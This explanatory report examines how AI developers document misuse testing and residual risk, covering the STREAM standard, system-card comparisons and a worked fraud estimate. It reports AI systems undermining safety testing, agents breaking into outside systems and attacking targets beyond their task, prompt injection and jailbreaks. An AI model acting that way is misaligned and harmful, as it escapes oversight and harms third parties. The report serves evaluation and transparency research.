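Three lead authors each expanded an earlier checklist by one of their colleagues, and the team merged their drafts into one standard. The team revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then scored two real reports with a late version to test whether their scores were similar, and the team clarified the wording where they differed. Including reviewers from AI companies probably made the standard more practical, but may also have made it less strict.

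STREAM assesses only how tests are reported, so a developer could satisfy every criterion by fully describing a badly designed test. Readers would then have the information they needed to see its flaws. The standard applies to one document at a time, so a human baseline in a separate research paper doesn't count unless the developer repeats it in the report. STREAM doesn't fully cover uplift studies or red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

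### Three model reports compared with STREAM

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had helped write the STREAM standard, applied it to reports that leading developers had published that spring, before STREAM existed. Their paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, covers some of the most detailed reports of the time. The table shows how many of the applicable criteria the developers met at least in part.

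| Developer and model | Evaluation | Criteria met at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Long-form Biorisk Questions | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported evaluation, from LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported evaluations, on virology and on weapons-related knowledge | 5 of 19 |

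These counts include half-met criteria, so full compliance was rarer. Reed and colleagues also pooled the three reports and found that 16 of the 23 criteria were met at least in part by one or more evaluations, including eight in full. Individual evaluations generally met far fewer. Different developers did well on different items. For a virology test, Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but not the human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human scores but not labelled confidence intervals, so each could have improved its report by adopting a rival's practice.

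No developer met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of the results that would have changed the overall conclusion. On the last point, Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how those tests would have combined to give a higher risk level. Developers may have worried about helping attackers or letting test questions leak into training data, but a single question with parts blacked out would reveal little.

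Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which could have misled readers by making the model look like a modest advance. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of that test.

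OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on that virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio later found scores of 44% for o3 and 35% for o1 in the harder format, which requires selecting every correct answer. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it, but the report would have been more helpful with a sentence on how the easier format might hide progress.

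Two analysts scored most evaluations independently, settled disagreements with the third author and invited the companies to comment, but only one analyst made the first assessment of Gemini's report. Three reports from one season can't show how developers report now, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed. Their results are better evidence of which items developers tend to neglect than of which company is most open.

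### Results that outsiders could not reproduce

A more recent review found that outsiders still can't check some things, even when the documents are fuller. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises the review, which was done by the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. The centre compared the June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed the documents and did not test the models.

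CAISS found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some headline results depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, private evaluation methods, very large computing budgets or settings that customers could not select. When Simula published its summary, Anthropic had shut down both models worldwide to comply with a US export control order, so for a time nobody outside the company could have rerun even the simpler tests.

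Similar practices were common in the OpenAI and Google cards. CAISS credited Anthropic with giving more information than either company about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. But Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination, and it had added a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on certain advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. An outside tester who encountered the safeguard could mistake the restriction for a lack of ability.

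Simula's most serious criticism was that Anthropic disclosed declines in safety quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. Tests by the UK's AI safety institute, which Anthropic included in the card, found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to test its behaviour. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at handling self-harm risks and at blocking prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file redirect the model.

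Simula's summary gives the sevenfold increase without the two rates behind it. The increase could be from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%, and a deployer might reasonably react differently to each. A checkable report needs both the rates and the number of attempts.

CAISS found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. The commentator Zvi points out in *GPT 5.5* that the score on one prompt-injection test fell from 99.8% for GPT-5.4-Thinking to 96.3% for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, or about eighteenfold. Zvi complains that OpenAI didn't describe exactly what it was measuring. He also considers 99.8% too high for a realistic test, since a test that a model almost always passes may not contain the attacks that matter.

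These problems extend well beyond misuse tests. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, mostly from a shared repository. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template. Where a developer and an outsider had reported on the same thing, developers gave none of these settings and outsiders gave 16.6% of them. A repository may miss settings that a developer published elsewhere, so the true gap could be smaller.

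Repeating a test is worthwhile because results often differ. One study found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

### Which misuses get tests

The most detailed misuse tests concern weapons and cyber attacks. Anthropic reports a series of cyber evaluations for Mythos 5.1, including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a test that an outside company, Irregular, ran using private challenges. Beam's average success rate ranged from 43% to 60% across categories of separate tasks, but it completed none of the full attack scenarios, so readers can see roughly where its ability ends. Irregular concluded that Beam could give skilled attackers limited help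 with narrow tasks.

Tests of everyday abuse tend to be safeguard evaluations, which measure whether a model's answers break the company's rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) groups prohibited content in one section, with separate tests on challenging and representative prompts. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI used conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use, which are probably more realistic than prompts that a tester invents. But a good score for refusing to write scam messages doesn't show how persuasive the messages are when the model does write them.

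Some model documentation addresses child sexual abuse material. Reflection paid two outside companies for 1,500 hours of red-teaming that covered child safety alongside weapons and cyber attack. The hours indicate effort, but readers also need to know how many attempts the testers made and how many succeeded. OpenAI describes classifiers that help keep explicit material, including sexual content involving minors, out of its training data, but readers would need test results to know how much the classifiers miss.

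Readers may find nothing about fraud, harassment and influence operations except a ban in the usage policy. Company safety frameworks that cover only catastrophic risks don't require tests of these misuses. STREAM began with chemical and biological misuse partly because national security specialists had studied it well and there was more agreement on what level of capability should cause concern; nobody has agreed on a comparable level for romance scams.

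Commercial incentives probably widen the gap. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. Developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse, often superficial, and declining for bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and differences in performance between groups more broadly and rigorously. In interviews, developers said that disclosures on topics like data sources and content moderators' working conditions got low priority unless they helped sell the product or meet a legal requirement.

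That study is only indirect evidence about misuse. Its seven categories include sensitive content, which includes hate speech and targeted violence, and privacy, which includes leaks of personal information, but none is specifically about fraud or influence operations. The study does suggest that when a developer's card doesn't report a test, readers can look for outside research, since someone may already have tested the model for hateful output. But only the developer knows what abuse it has detected on its own service.

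Developers could test everyday misuse in more informative ways, as these examples show.

| Misuse | What a refusal rate leaves open | A more informative result |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Whether the model's messages deceive anyone | The share of volunteers who believe a message from the model, compared with one from a human scammer |
| Harassment | Whether many mild messages add up to a campaign | The share of long conversations in which the model keeps helping after the target has asked the user to stop |
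| Sexual abuse imagery | Whether people can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy | An authorised body's finding on whether an altered copy can produce such images |
| Influence operations | Whether the model saves a campaign time or money | The time a small team needs to produce a week of convincing posts with and without the model |

A developer may have a good reason for reporting no result from some of these tests, and it should give that reason. A fraud study has to protect its volunteers from real losses and explain the study to them afterwards. In many countries, generating sexual images of children is illegal, even to test whether a model can do it.

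### Rewriting a thin result

If a developer writes that its chatbot "refused most harmful requests", readers can't tell whether it refused 51% or 99% of them, or whether they were about swearing or nerve agents. The version below covers one kind of misuse, and all its details are invented.

| Item | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| Threat | A fraudster with no technical skill uses the public chat service to write messages that pose as a bank or tax office |
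| Test items | 300 requests that two former fraud investigators wrote from real cases. A typical one asks for a text message telling a pensioner to move savings to a "safe account" |
| Version and safeguards | The version released on 3 March 2026, with the same filters as the public service |
| Effort | Testers made each request directly and, after a refusal, reworded it up to five times. They spent 60 hours on each model |
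| Scoring | Two graders, who did not know which model had written a reply, counted it as help if a fraudster could send it unchanged. They agreed on 94% of replies |
| Result | The model refused 276 direct requests (92%). It still refused 201 after rewording (67%, with a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 72%) |
| Comparison | The previous model refused 270 direct requests (90%) and still refused 222 after rewording (74%) |
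| Pass mark | Before the test, the developer set a pass mark of 80% after rewording. The model failed, so the developer added monitoring of new accounts |
| False alarms | The model also refused 33 of 300 legitimate requests (11%), such as one for a bank's fraud-awareness course |

"Refused most harmful requests" would be true of both the 92% and the 67%, but the 67% matters more because a fraudster is likely to try more than once. The new model did slightly better than the old one on direct requests and worse after rewording. The fall from 222 to 201 is small enough that chance could explain it, so the developer shouldn't claim either progress or a clear decline. The comparison is with the previous model rather than a human baseline because readers would learn little about the filter from how often people would refuse the same requests.

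The false alarms matter because a model can reach a perfect refusal rate by refusing everything. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting false alarms together with how easily people can get past the safeguards. It also recommends separate results for each major way of offering the model, since one platform may have weaker filters than another. For this chatbot, the developer would need separate figures for business customers who can switch the filter off, and none of the results would apply to copies people run on their own machines.

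A small developer may not be able to afford 60 hours of testing or two fraud investigators. It can still report that one employee made 40 direct requests for scam messages, that the model refused 31, and that nobody tried rewording the requests. This is weak evidence, but a deployer can see how weak it is and start its own tests with reworded requests.

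## Stating the risk that remains after safeguards

If a chatbot refuses 92% of requests for scam messages in a test, that is evidence of how well a safeguard works. A bank deciding whether to rely on the service also wants to know how much fraud will still get through, and whether the developer considers that amount acceptable. To estimate how much will get through, the developer has to combine the test result with an estimate of how often people will attempt the fraud. Someone then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

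### From inherent risk to a signed decision

In the process that Ziosi and colleagues draw from ISO standards, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it identifies or analyses any particular risk. A developer who sets them later can adjust them to fit the result. For a single misuse, the steps are:

1. Decide how much harm from this misuse would be acceptable.
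2. Estimate the inherent risk from how often people would attempt the misuse and how much harm each success would do.
3. Add safeguards and test how many attempts they stop in the setting where the model will run.
4. Estimate the residual risk, with a range and a list of assumptions.
5. Compare the estimate with the criterion. A named person then accepts the risk or orders more safeguards, a narrower release or no release.

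Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows a similar order for severe risks. The company first compares a model's abilities with a set of thresholds, mainly Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. If a model reaches a threshold for misuse, the company develops and tests safeguards, then assesses the residual risk. For a Critical Capability Level, it also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. The company releases the model only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable, but the framework doesn't identify the committee or executive responsible.

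The entry should name the person who accepted the remaining risk, because accepting it is a judgement. Testers can estimate, for example, that 80 frauds a month will succeed, but testing can't show whether 80 is too many. The person who signs decides that on behalf of people who will never see the document, so it should be someone with the power to delay the release. The entry should also give the date of the decision and the events that would reopen it.

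Ziosi and colleagues do not count accepting a risk or transferring it to another party as mitigation, because neither reduces harm. A developer should therefore record acceptance as a decision, not list it as a safeguard.

### Statements that are easy to mistake for residual risk

A list of safeguards, such as "We use filters, monitoring and account bans", doesn't show how much risk remains. It would be equally true of a service that stops nearly all fraud and one that stops very little. A claim about effectiveness can still be too vague to show the remaining risk. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's measures against abuse "are able to curtail a majority of the risk". If fraudsters made 1,000 attempts, that statement would be true whether one or 499 of them succeeded.

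A statement that a model has not crossed a threshold is about inherent risk. Google DeepMind's framework treats a model that reaches no threshold as acceptable because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to the harms in question. This is a reasonable way to decide which models need the full procedure, but the misuse thresholds cover only weapons, cyber attacks and large-scale manipulation, so a model used for ordinary fraud could fall below all of them.

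Reporting only that a model is below a threshold also doesn't show how close it is to reaching it. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of a Google document older than the current framework, the model had reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks but not the critical level. Google sets alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. "Not critical" therefore applies both to this model and to one that can barely write code, although this model needs much closer monitoring.

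A favourable risk rating may not settle whether to release a model. hugobowne's notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview record that Anthropic considered its safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons sufficient and the remaining catastrophic risk very low. Anthropic still limited the model to partners working on defensive cybersecurity because of the model's cyber abilities, although the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. Someone who read only the weapons rating would not know why Anthropic restricted access.

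### A worked estimate for a voice-cloning service

Suppose the developer of the voice-cloning model also offers it as an online service, with a filter that checks each request for signs of fraud. The developer expects fraudsters to make 1,000 attempts a month. Before launch, testers make 200 attempts and the filter stops 184 of them, or 92%. (All the figures are invented.) The estimate is:

Successful attempts = total attempts × (1 − share stopped) = 1,000 × 0.08 = 80 a month

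Another 200 attempts might have produced a slightly different share. The simple formula for a confidence interval becomes less reliable when a share is close to 0% or 100%, so the Wilson interval is a better choice here. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes a model released in September 2026, uses it for some results. For a share p of n attempts, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

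[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

With p = 0.92 and n = 200, this gives about 87% to 95%. Between 5.0% and 12.6% of attempts would therefore get past the filter, or about 50 to 126 a month.

That range reflects only the size of the test. The estimate also depends on several assumptions that the test can't check.

| Assumption | If it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a month | With 3,000 attempts, about 240 succeed |
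| Real fraudsters behave like the testers | If the filter stops only 80% of their attempts, 200 succeed |
| The filter and the fraudsters' methods stay the same | Once a trick for getting past the filter spreads online, successes may rise within days |
| Every clip that gets past the filter does harm | If only 55% of the people who hear the clips believe them, 44 of the 80 deceive anyone |

The assumption about behaviour is probably the weakest, because criminals can spend far longer than testers looking for a way past the filter. If the filter stops only 80% of professional attempts, the true figure is 200, well outside the range of 50 to 126. Repeating the test with the same testers would not reveal the mistake.

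Retries matter too. If 100 fraudsters each try ten times, the expected number of successful clips is still 80. But if every attempt has the same independent 8% chance, a fraudster's chance of getting at least one clip is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%, and one clip may be all the fraud needs. Results over repeated attempts are therefore more useful than a single rate. OpenAI's Astra card includes such a result for prompt injection, from the outside testing company Gray Swan. The estimated chance that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

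The calculation no longer applies once people can download the weights, because the filter protects only the online service. Google DeepMind warns that releasing weights may also let people remove the safeguards trained into a model. The developer also can no longer count attempts.

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 monthly attempts move to downloaded copies with no working safeguard. The online service lets through 8% of the remaining 600, or 48, and all 400 attempts on downloaded copies succeed. Fraud through the service falls from 80 to 48, but total fraud rises more than fivefold, from 80 to 448. A developer who offers a model both ways therefore needs to state the residual risk separately for each. For the downloaded copies, it should be close to the inherent risk unless there is evidence that some safeguard still works.

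A statement for the online service could look like this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Scope | Fraud with voices cloned through the online service. Downloaded copies have a separate statement |
| Inherent risk | About 1,000 attempts a month, based on abuse at two similar services. The true number could be three times as high |
| Safeguard | The filter stopped 184 of 200 test attempts |
| Residual risk | About 80 successful attempts a month, or 50 to 126 allowing for the size of the test |
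| Weakest assumption | Real fraudsters are no better than the testers at avoiding the filter |
| Criterion | Fewer than 100 a month, which the company set before the test |
| Decision | The range extends above 100, so the company will serve only customers whose identity it has checked, for three months |
| Accepted by | The chief operating officer, 2 March 2026 |
| Review | 2 June 2026, or as soon as the company confirms 40 frauds in one month |

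A developer might have reported only the best estimate of 80, which meets the criterion. Giving the range as well shows why the company chose a narrower release.

### How three developers word it

In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi suggests judging such statements by whether an outside reader can follow a system card from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and some account of residual risk. If a step is missing, the company may still have been candid, but the reader mostly has to trust its judgement.

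Anthropic describes the level of risk in words, but its most prominent ratings don't concern misuse. Its report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 rates the risk "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means actions the model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe, and the report excludes threats in which people's intentional harm plays a central role. A bank therefore can't use this rating to judge the risk of fraud.

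Anthropic mostly explains its ratings by comparing models. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* quotes its rating of alignment risk for that model, released in May 2026, as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". In June, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Sonnet 5 "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Zvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes nearly the same wording for the July model as for Opus 4.8. These comparisons are useful because they disclose that risk has risen. But without a definition of "very low", readers can't tell how much it rose or how much further it could rise before the label changed.

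The executive summary of the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 first described alignment risk as "low". On 25 June, Anthropic changed this to "very low" to match the body of the card. The first wording was a simple mistake, but readers had no scale for checking either description.

When one model's risk is judged by comparison with another's, a mistake about the first can also carry over to the second. Anthropic concluded overall from its policy tests that Opus 4.8 did not advance what its most capable model could already do. If the company had underestimated the stronger model's risk, its reassurance about Opus 4.8 would also be too strong. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits. But it argues that some of the card's reassuring conclusions are stronger than the methods justify,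 because they rest on comparisons or tests that other findings in the card put in doubt. The post doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

Anthropic's longer reports give readers more claims they can dispute. The February *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on sabotage into separate claims. One is about what to expect given experience with earlier models and the way training rewards a model, and another is about the results of alignment tests. A reader who rejects one claim can see how much of the case remains.

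OpenAI judges whether its safeguards are sufficient and describes specific weaknesses. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI promised in *Path to Astra* to be "transparent about what risks remain". Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber attacks, the highest in its Preparedness Framework, and also reached the lower High level for biological and chemical risks. After an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The published account summarizes a longer internal report and omits details that might help attackers.

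Some of the weaknesses the card reports are specific enough for a deployer to act on, for example when choosing how to connect to the model. OpenAI warns that its monitor for unauthorised actions by the model may miss some of them, and that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. The monitor doesn't cover Astra in one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, and in another it can raise an alert about certain requests but can't automatically pause the conversation.

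Test results in the card also show what gets through particular safeguards. SecureBio found that Astra's protected version refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About 17% therefore received some kind of answer, though SecureBio had noted in its earlier assessment that such answers vary widely in how dangerous they are. Four outside companies looked for jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches and addressed them, but it considers it likely that some widely reusable ones exist for any model of this type.

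Readers can't combine these results into an overall figure without knowing how often the safeguards fail together. Without its surrounding safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of one set of cyber jailbreaks. Suppose a separate monitor missed 10% of harmful requests. If the two failed independently, 0.85% of the jailbreaks (8.5% × 10%) would get past both. If the jailbreaks that got past the model also tended to get past the monitor, the share could be as high as 8.5%. OpenAI trains its biology classifiers separately from the model so that they are less likely to fail together, but the size of the benefit depends on how often they still fail together.

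Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company judges whether residual risk is "acceptable". It may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, the company reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. The framework's capability thresholds use a different baseline, measuring the extra harm compared with a world without generative AI.

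Either baseline can be sensible, but they measure different things. Users commit 80 frauds a month with this voice service, but closing it might prevent few of them if fraudsters could easily switch to a rival. Two developers could also each point to the other's model and conclude that their own adds almost no harm, even if the total harm from both were large. A developer that compares its model with a rival should therefore name the rival and report the total harm as well as the added harm.

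| Developer | Typical wording | What the developer measures it against | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Very low" | Mostly its own other models | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Safeguards are "sufficient" | The risks in its Preparedness Framework | Its leadership, after advice from an internal group |
| Google DeepMind | "Acceptable" | Its own thresholds, and what other public models offer | An unnamed governance function |

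In each case, the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable, though outsiders such as SecureBio supply evidence.

### Comparing a rating with later incidents

In June 2026, Anthropic corrected its risk rating for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from "low" to "very low." Within two months, its August risk report, which should also cover Fable 5, raised the estimate back to "low" as the company's considered view. The report also discussed the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

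The incidents don't prove that the June rating was careless, because the rating concerned catastrophe, and an incident during a test can be serious without being catastrophic. A small probability is also compatible with an occasional bad event. The incidents matter more for the reasoning behind the rating. If that reasoning relied on the model staying within the limits of its tests, an incident in which a model exceeded those limits would weaken the reasoning even if nobody suffered lasting harm.

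To avoid hindsight, a reviewer should consider what the developer knew or could have tested when it published the rating. GPT-6 Astra's card shows why this is hard. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. After the break-in, OpenAI built a new test from very difficult problems of the same kind and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked that target in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort setting, while Astra never did.

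OpenAI designed the test after the incident had revealed what to test for, so the older model's rate of 55.4% doesn't show that its weakness was obvious beforehand. The company also says that Astra's result of zero doesn't establish that the model would respect limits in other situations. The next incident may involve a temptation that nobody has thought to include in a test.

A period without incidents is also weak evidence that a rating was right. Zvi argues, in his discussion of Opus 4.8, that the lack of a disaster so far only slightly reduces the concern that risk is growing. Suppose one assessor puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 5%. The first expects a year without one with 99% probability and the second with 95%, so such a year gives almost no reason to prefer either estimate. Estimates of frequent misuse are much easier to check, because a provider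 that expects 80 frauds a month will soon have plenty of cases to count.

### Should the statement contain a number?

The main argument for numbers is that they can be shown to be wrong. If the developer of the voice service predicts 50 to 126 successful frauds a month and its investigators confirm 300, it has to revise the estimate and explain the error. A developer who described the risk only as "low" would not face this test. A low count wouldn't show that the estimate was too high, however, because many victims never report a fraud. Numbers also let a manager compare the cost of a better filter with the losses it would prevent.

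Critics can reply that a number looks more scientific than the evidence behind it. Suppose the voice developer repeats its test with 2,000 attempts and the filter again stops 92%. The range narrows to between 69 and 93 frauds a month, which now meets the criterion of fewer than 100. But the larger test doesn't show whether professionals behave like testers, and a reader may trust the narrower range more even though the largest source of error hasn't changed. A published target also gives staff a reason to choose test attempts that the filter handles well.

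The objection is strongest for rare catastrophes. Nobody has a monthly count of attempts to make a biological weapon with a chatbot, so any figure for the residual risk, such as 0.3% a year, would depend mainly on the opinions of the experts consulted and be just as subjective. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments of severe risks often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

But describing a risk in words can also suggest that a developer knows more than it does. "Very low" sounds like a measurement, yet one reader may take it to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million. If a developer replaces a doubtful number with an undefined word, the claim becomes harder to criticise but has no more evidence behind it.

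A developer can give numbers for what it has counted and explain its judgments in words. For fraud, it could give a full estimate with its range and assumptions. For biological weapons, it could report the share of test requests that the safeguards refused, then state that it doesn't know how many people would try or how many would have the skill to use an answer. If it still calls the risk "low", it should say roughly what probability and scale of harm that means, and which finding would raise the rating to "moderate".

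## Templates, timing and updates

Producing a risk statement with a test result, a range and a signed decision takes several people and often several weeks. But many model cards are the work of one person who fills in a form after the model is finished. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues) examined 456,545 Hugging Face models that were ready for use in June 2024 and found that individuals rather than organisations had contributed about 88%. Hugging Face's guidance divides the work on a card among developers, experts on social effects and managers, so someone working alone has to do all three jobs. In the company's own research, people described the risk section as the longest and hardest part of a card.

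Dividing the work makes sense because no one person knows enough. The engineer who trained the voice-cloning model knows that it can copy a voice from ten seconds of speech. The support staff know which customers have complained about stolen voices, and a fraud specialist knows how accounts clerks check payments.

Starting the documentation early also gives developers more ways to deal with a problem. A developer that predicts fraudulent voicemails while still designing the product can add a consent check or decide not to publish the weights. If it makes the same prediction after announcing a launch date, it may change only the wording of the model card.

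The last people to edit the documentation, often lawyers or security staff, can change its meaning. The developer can log every cut, the reason for it and who made it. Any cut that alters the statement of residual risk should go back to the person who accepted that risk, because the public version may no longer match what they agreed to.

### What a template can prompt

Templates list what writers should cover, but writers can ignore them, as the tens of thousands of unfilled risk sections on Hugging Face show. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023), Bhat, Coursey and colleagues checked 132 documents from Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub and company websites against 22 yes-or-no questions based on the 2019 model card proposal. Only 32% covered situations in which people should not use the model. About 35% discussed ethics or bias, and fewer than 10% described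 how the developer had handled an ethical problem.

Hugging Face labels each model's description a "model card" and offers training on how to write one, but only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards in the sample discussed ethics or bias. Cards were more complete where developers had chosen to adopt the format, on GitHub or in companies. Those developers probably already cared more about documentation, so the format itself may explain little of the difference.

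Bhat and colleagues argue that encouragement to document a model has to come while people are building it. Their tool, DocML, works inside a computational notebook, a document in which data scientists write code and see its results. A panel beside the code shows the sections of a model card. Users can hover over a heading to read what belongs there, and some headings link to good examples. A warning appears if a section is still empty when the user exports the card. Users can also link sections to the code they describe, which makes both easier to find when something changes.

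The researchers tested DocML with 16 people who had shared a model before. Everyone first learned about the model card proposal, then eight worked with DocML and eight without it. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve a poor model card, and another 20 to build a new model and update the card. The researchers did not tell participants that the original card contradicted the notebook in three places.

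| Result | With DocML | Without DocML |
|---|---|---|
| People who added text on ethics | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| People who kept the notebook and card consistent in the first task | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Contradictions corrected, out of three per person | 9 of 24 | 10 of 24 |

A technical fault weakens the result on ethics, because one of the three people who wrote about ethics could not use DocML until the end of the second task. Chance is also a plausible explanation. If three of the 16 participants were going to write about ethics anyway, a random split would put all three in the DocML group one time in ten. The three wrote about sensitive data, such as race, and about the model's effect on particular groups, but not about deliberate misuse.

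DocML probably helped with consistency, because it keeps the card's text inside the notebook, so users have only one copy to edit. But participants who used it corrected no more of the original contradictions than participants without it. A card can agree with the developer's notes and still be wrong, so someone has to check both against the model. The study lasted about an hour, which is too short to show whether people keep reading the prompts once they are familiar with them.

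For misuse, the wording of a template's questions probably matters as much as when they are asked. "Describe the model's risks" makes it easy to answer "may be misused for deception". That answer looks incomplete on a form with separate fields for the actor, use, victim and evidence. The evidence field should accept "we have not tested this", or writers may fill it with generic caveats. An open field at the end leaves room for misuses that the form's designers did not foresee.

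### Filling in a card automatically

Software can draft a whole card in minutes. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, describe CardGen, which uses a language model to answer 31 questions based on Hugging Face's template. One of them asks how people might foreseeably misuse the model. CardGen takes its information from the model's research paper and the introductory file in its code repository. For each question, it works as follows:

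1. The language model breaks the question into smaller ones.
2. It picks the sections of the two documents that seem most likely to contain the answers.
3. It writes a provisional answer from its general knowledge, and the software looks for passages that resemble it.
4. It writes the final answer from those passages, in an assigned role such as developer or ethicist.

The provisional answer helps because relevant passages usually look more like answers than questions. It could also steer the search towards risks that the language model is already likely to predict. In a test with GPT-3.5, this step made the answers to four important questions more faithful to the sources, but the answer on bias, risks and limitations became slightly less faithful.

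Liu and colleagues had people compare human-written cards for 50 models with cards generated by seven language models. Hugging Face staff, not the models' developers, had written the human versions. The table gives some of the results.

| Measure | Human-written | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 1.92 | 7.28 | 5.99 | 5.24 |
| Accuracy | 6.66 | 6.56 | 6.04 | 4.51 |
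| Understandability | 2.49 | 7.11 | 6.21 | 4.99 |

The eight scores for each measure add up to 36, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 8, so they appear to be average ranks, with 8 the best. The human-written cards therefore usually ranked among the least complete but the most accurate. Ranks don't show how large the differences were, or whether the best card was good enough to publish. Length may have helped with completeness, since the GPT-3.5 cards averaged about 4,000 words and the human-written ones about 700.

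In the automatically generated cards, statements about risk were less well supported than statements about test results. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to score, out of 100, how well the retrieved passages supported each answer. GPT-4's own cards scored 86 for the summary of results and 64 for bias, risks and limitations, while GPT-3.5's scored 83 and 55. An unsupported statement may still be true, but the developer who publishes it has no evidence to show readers.

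Research papers often contain little about risk, which helps explain the difference. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, had three language models draft cards from the papers, code repositories and hub pages of 2,541 models and datasets. The drafts were especially alike on ethical considerations, mainly because, according to the researchers, the sources contained so little on the subject that the models all wrote similar placeholder text. Agreement between several automatic drafts therefore doesn't confirm that they are accurate.

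Zhang and colleagues then had ten language models write cards from the research papers alone and compared these with reference cards. On average, the models covered more than 70% of the reference entries on basic details and performance, but fewer than half of those on ethics. The best model rarely invented anything but left out 21% of the entries in the reference model cards. Language models had also produced the reference cards, so the comparison doesn't show how many real risks the new cards missed.

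Software that fills in model cards automatically can copy mistakes from its sources. Liu and colleagues warn that papers may overstate what a model can do, and that relying heavily on templates could make cards more alike and leave out new issues. Suppose the paper on the voice-cloning model claims that its watermark "survives compression", after a test on music files. The software copies the claim accurately into the card. A bank assumes the claim covers telephone calls and relies on the watermark, which often fails on calls.

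Language models also make up details. Liu and colleagues found invented facts and reference links in the output of every model they tried. In a risk section, the most harmful invention may be a claim about a routine-sounding safeguard or test, such as that the developer "tested the model for impersonation". The developer may not notice it among 4,000 words of mostly correct text.

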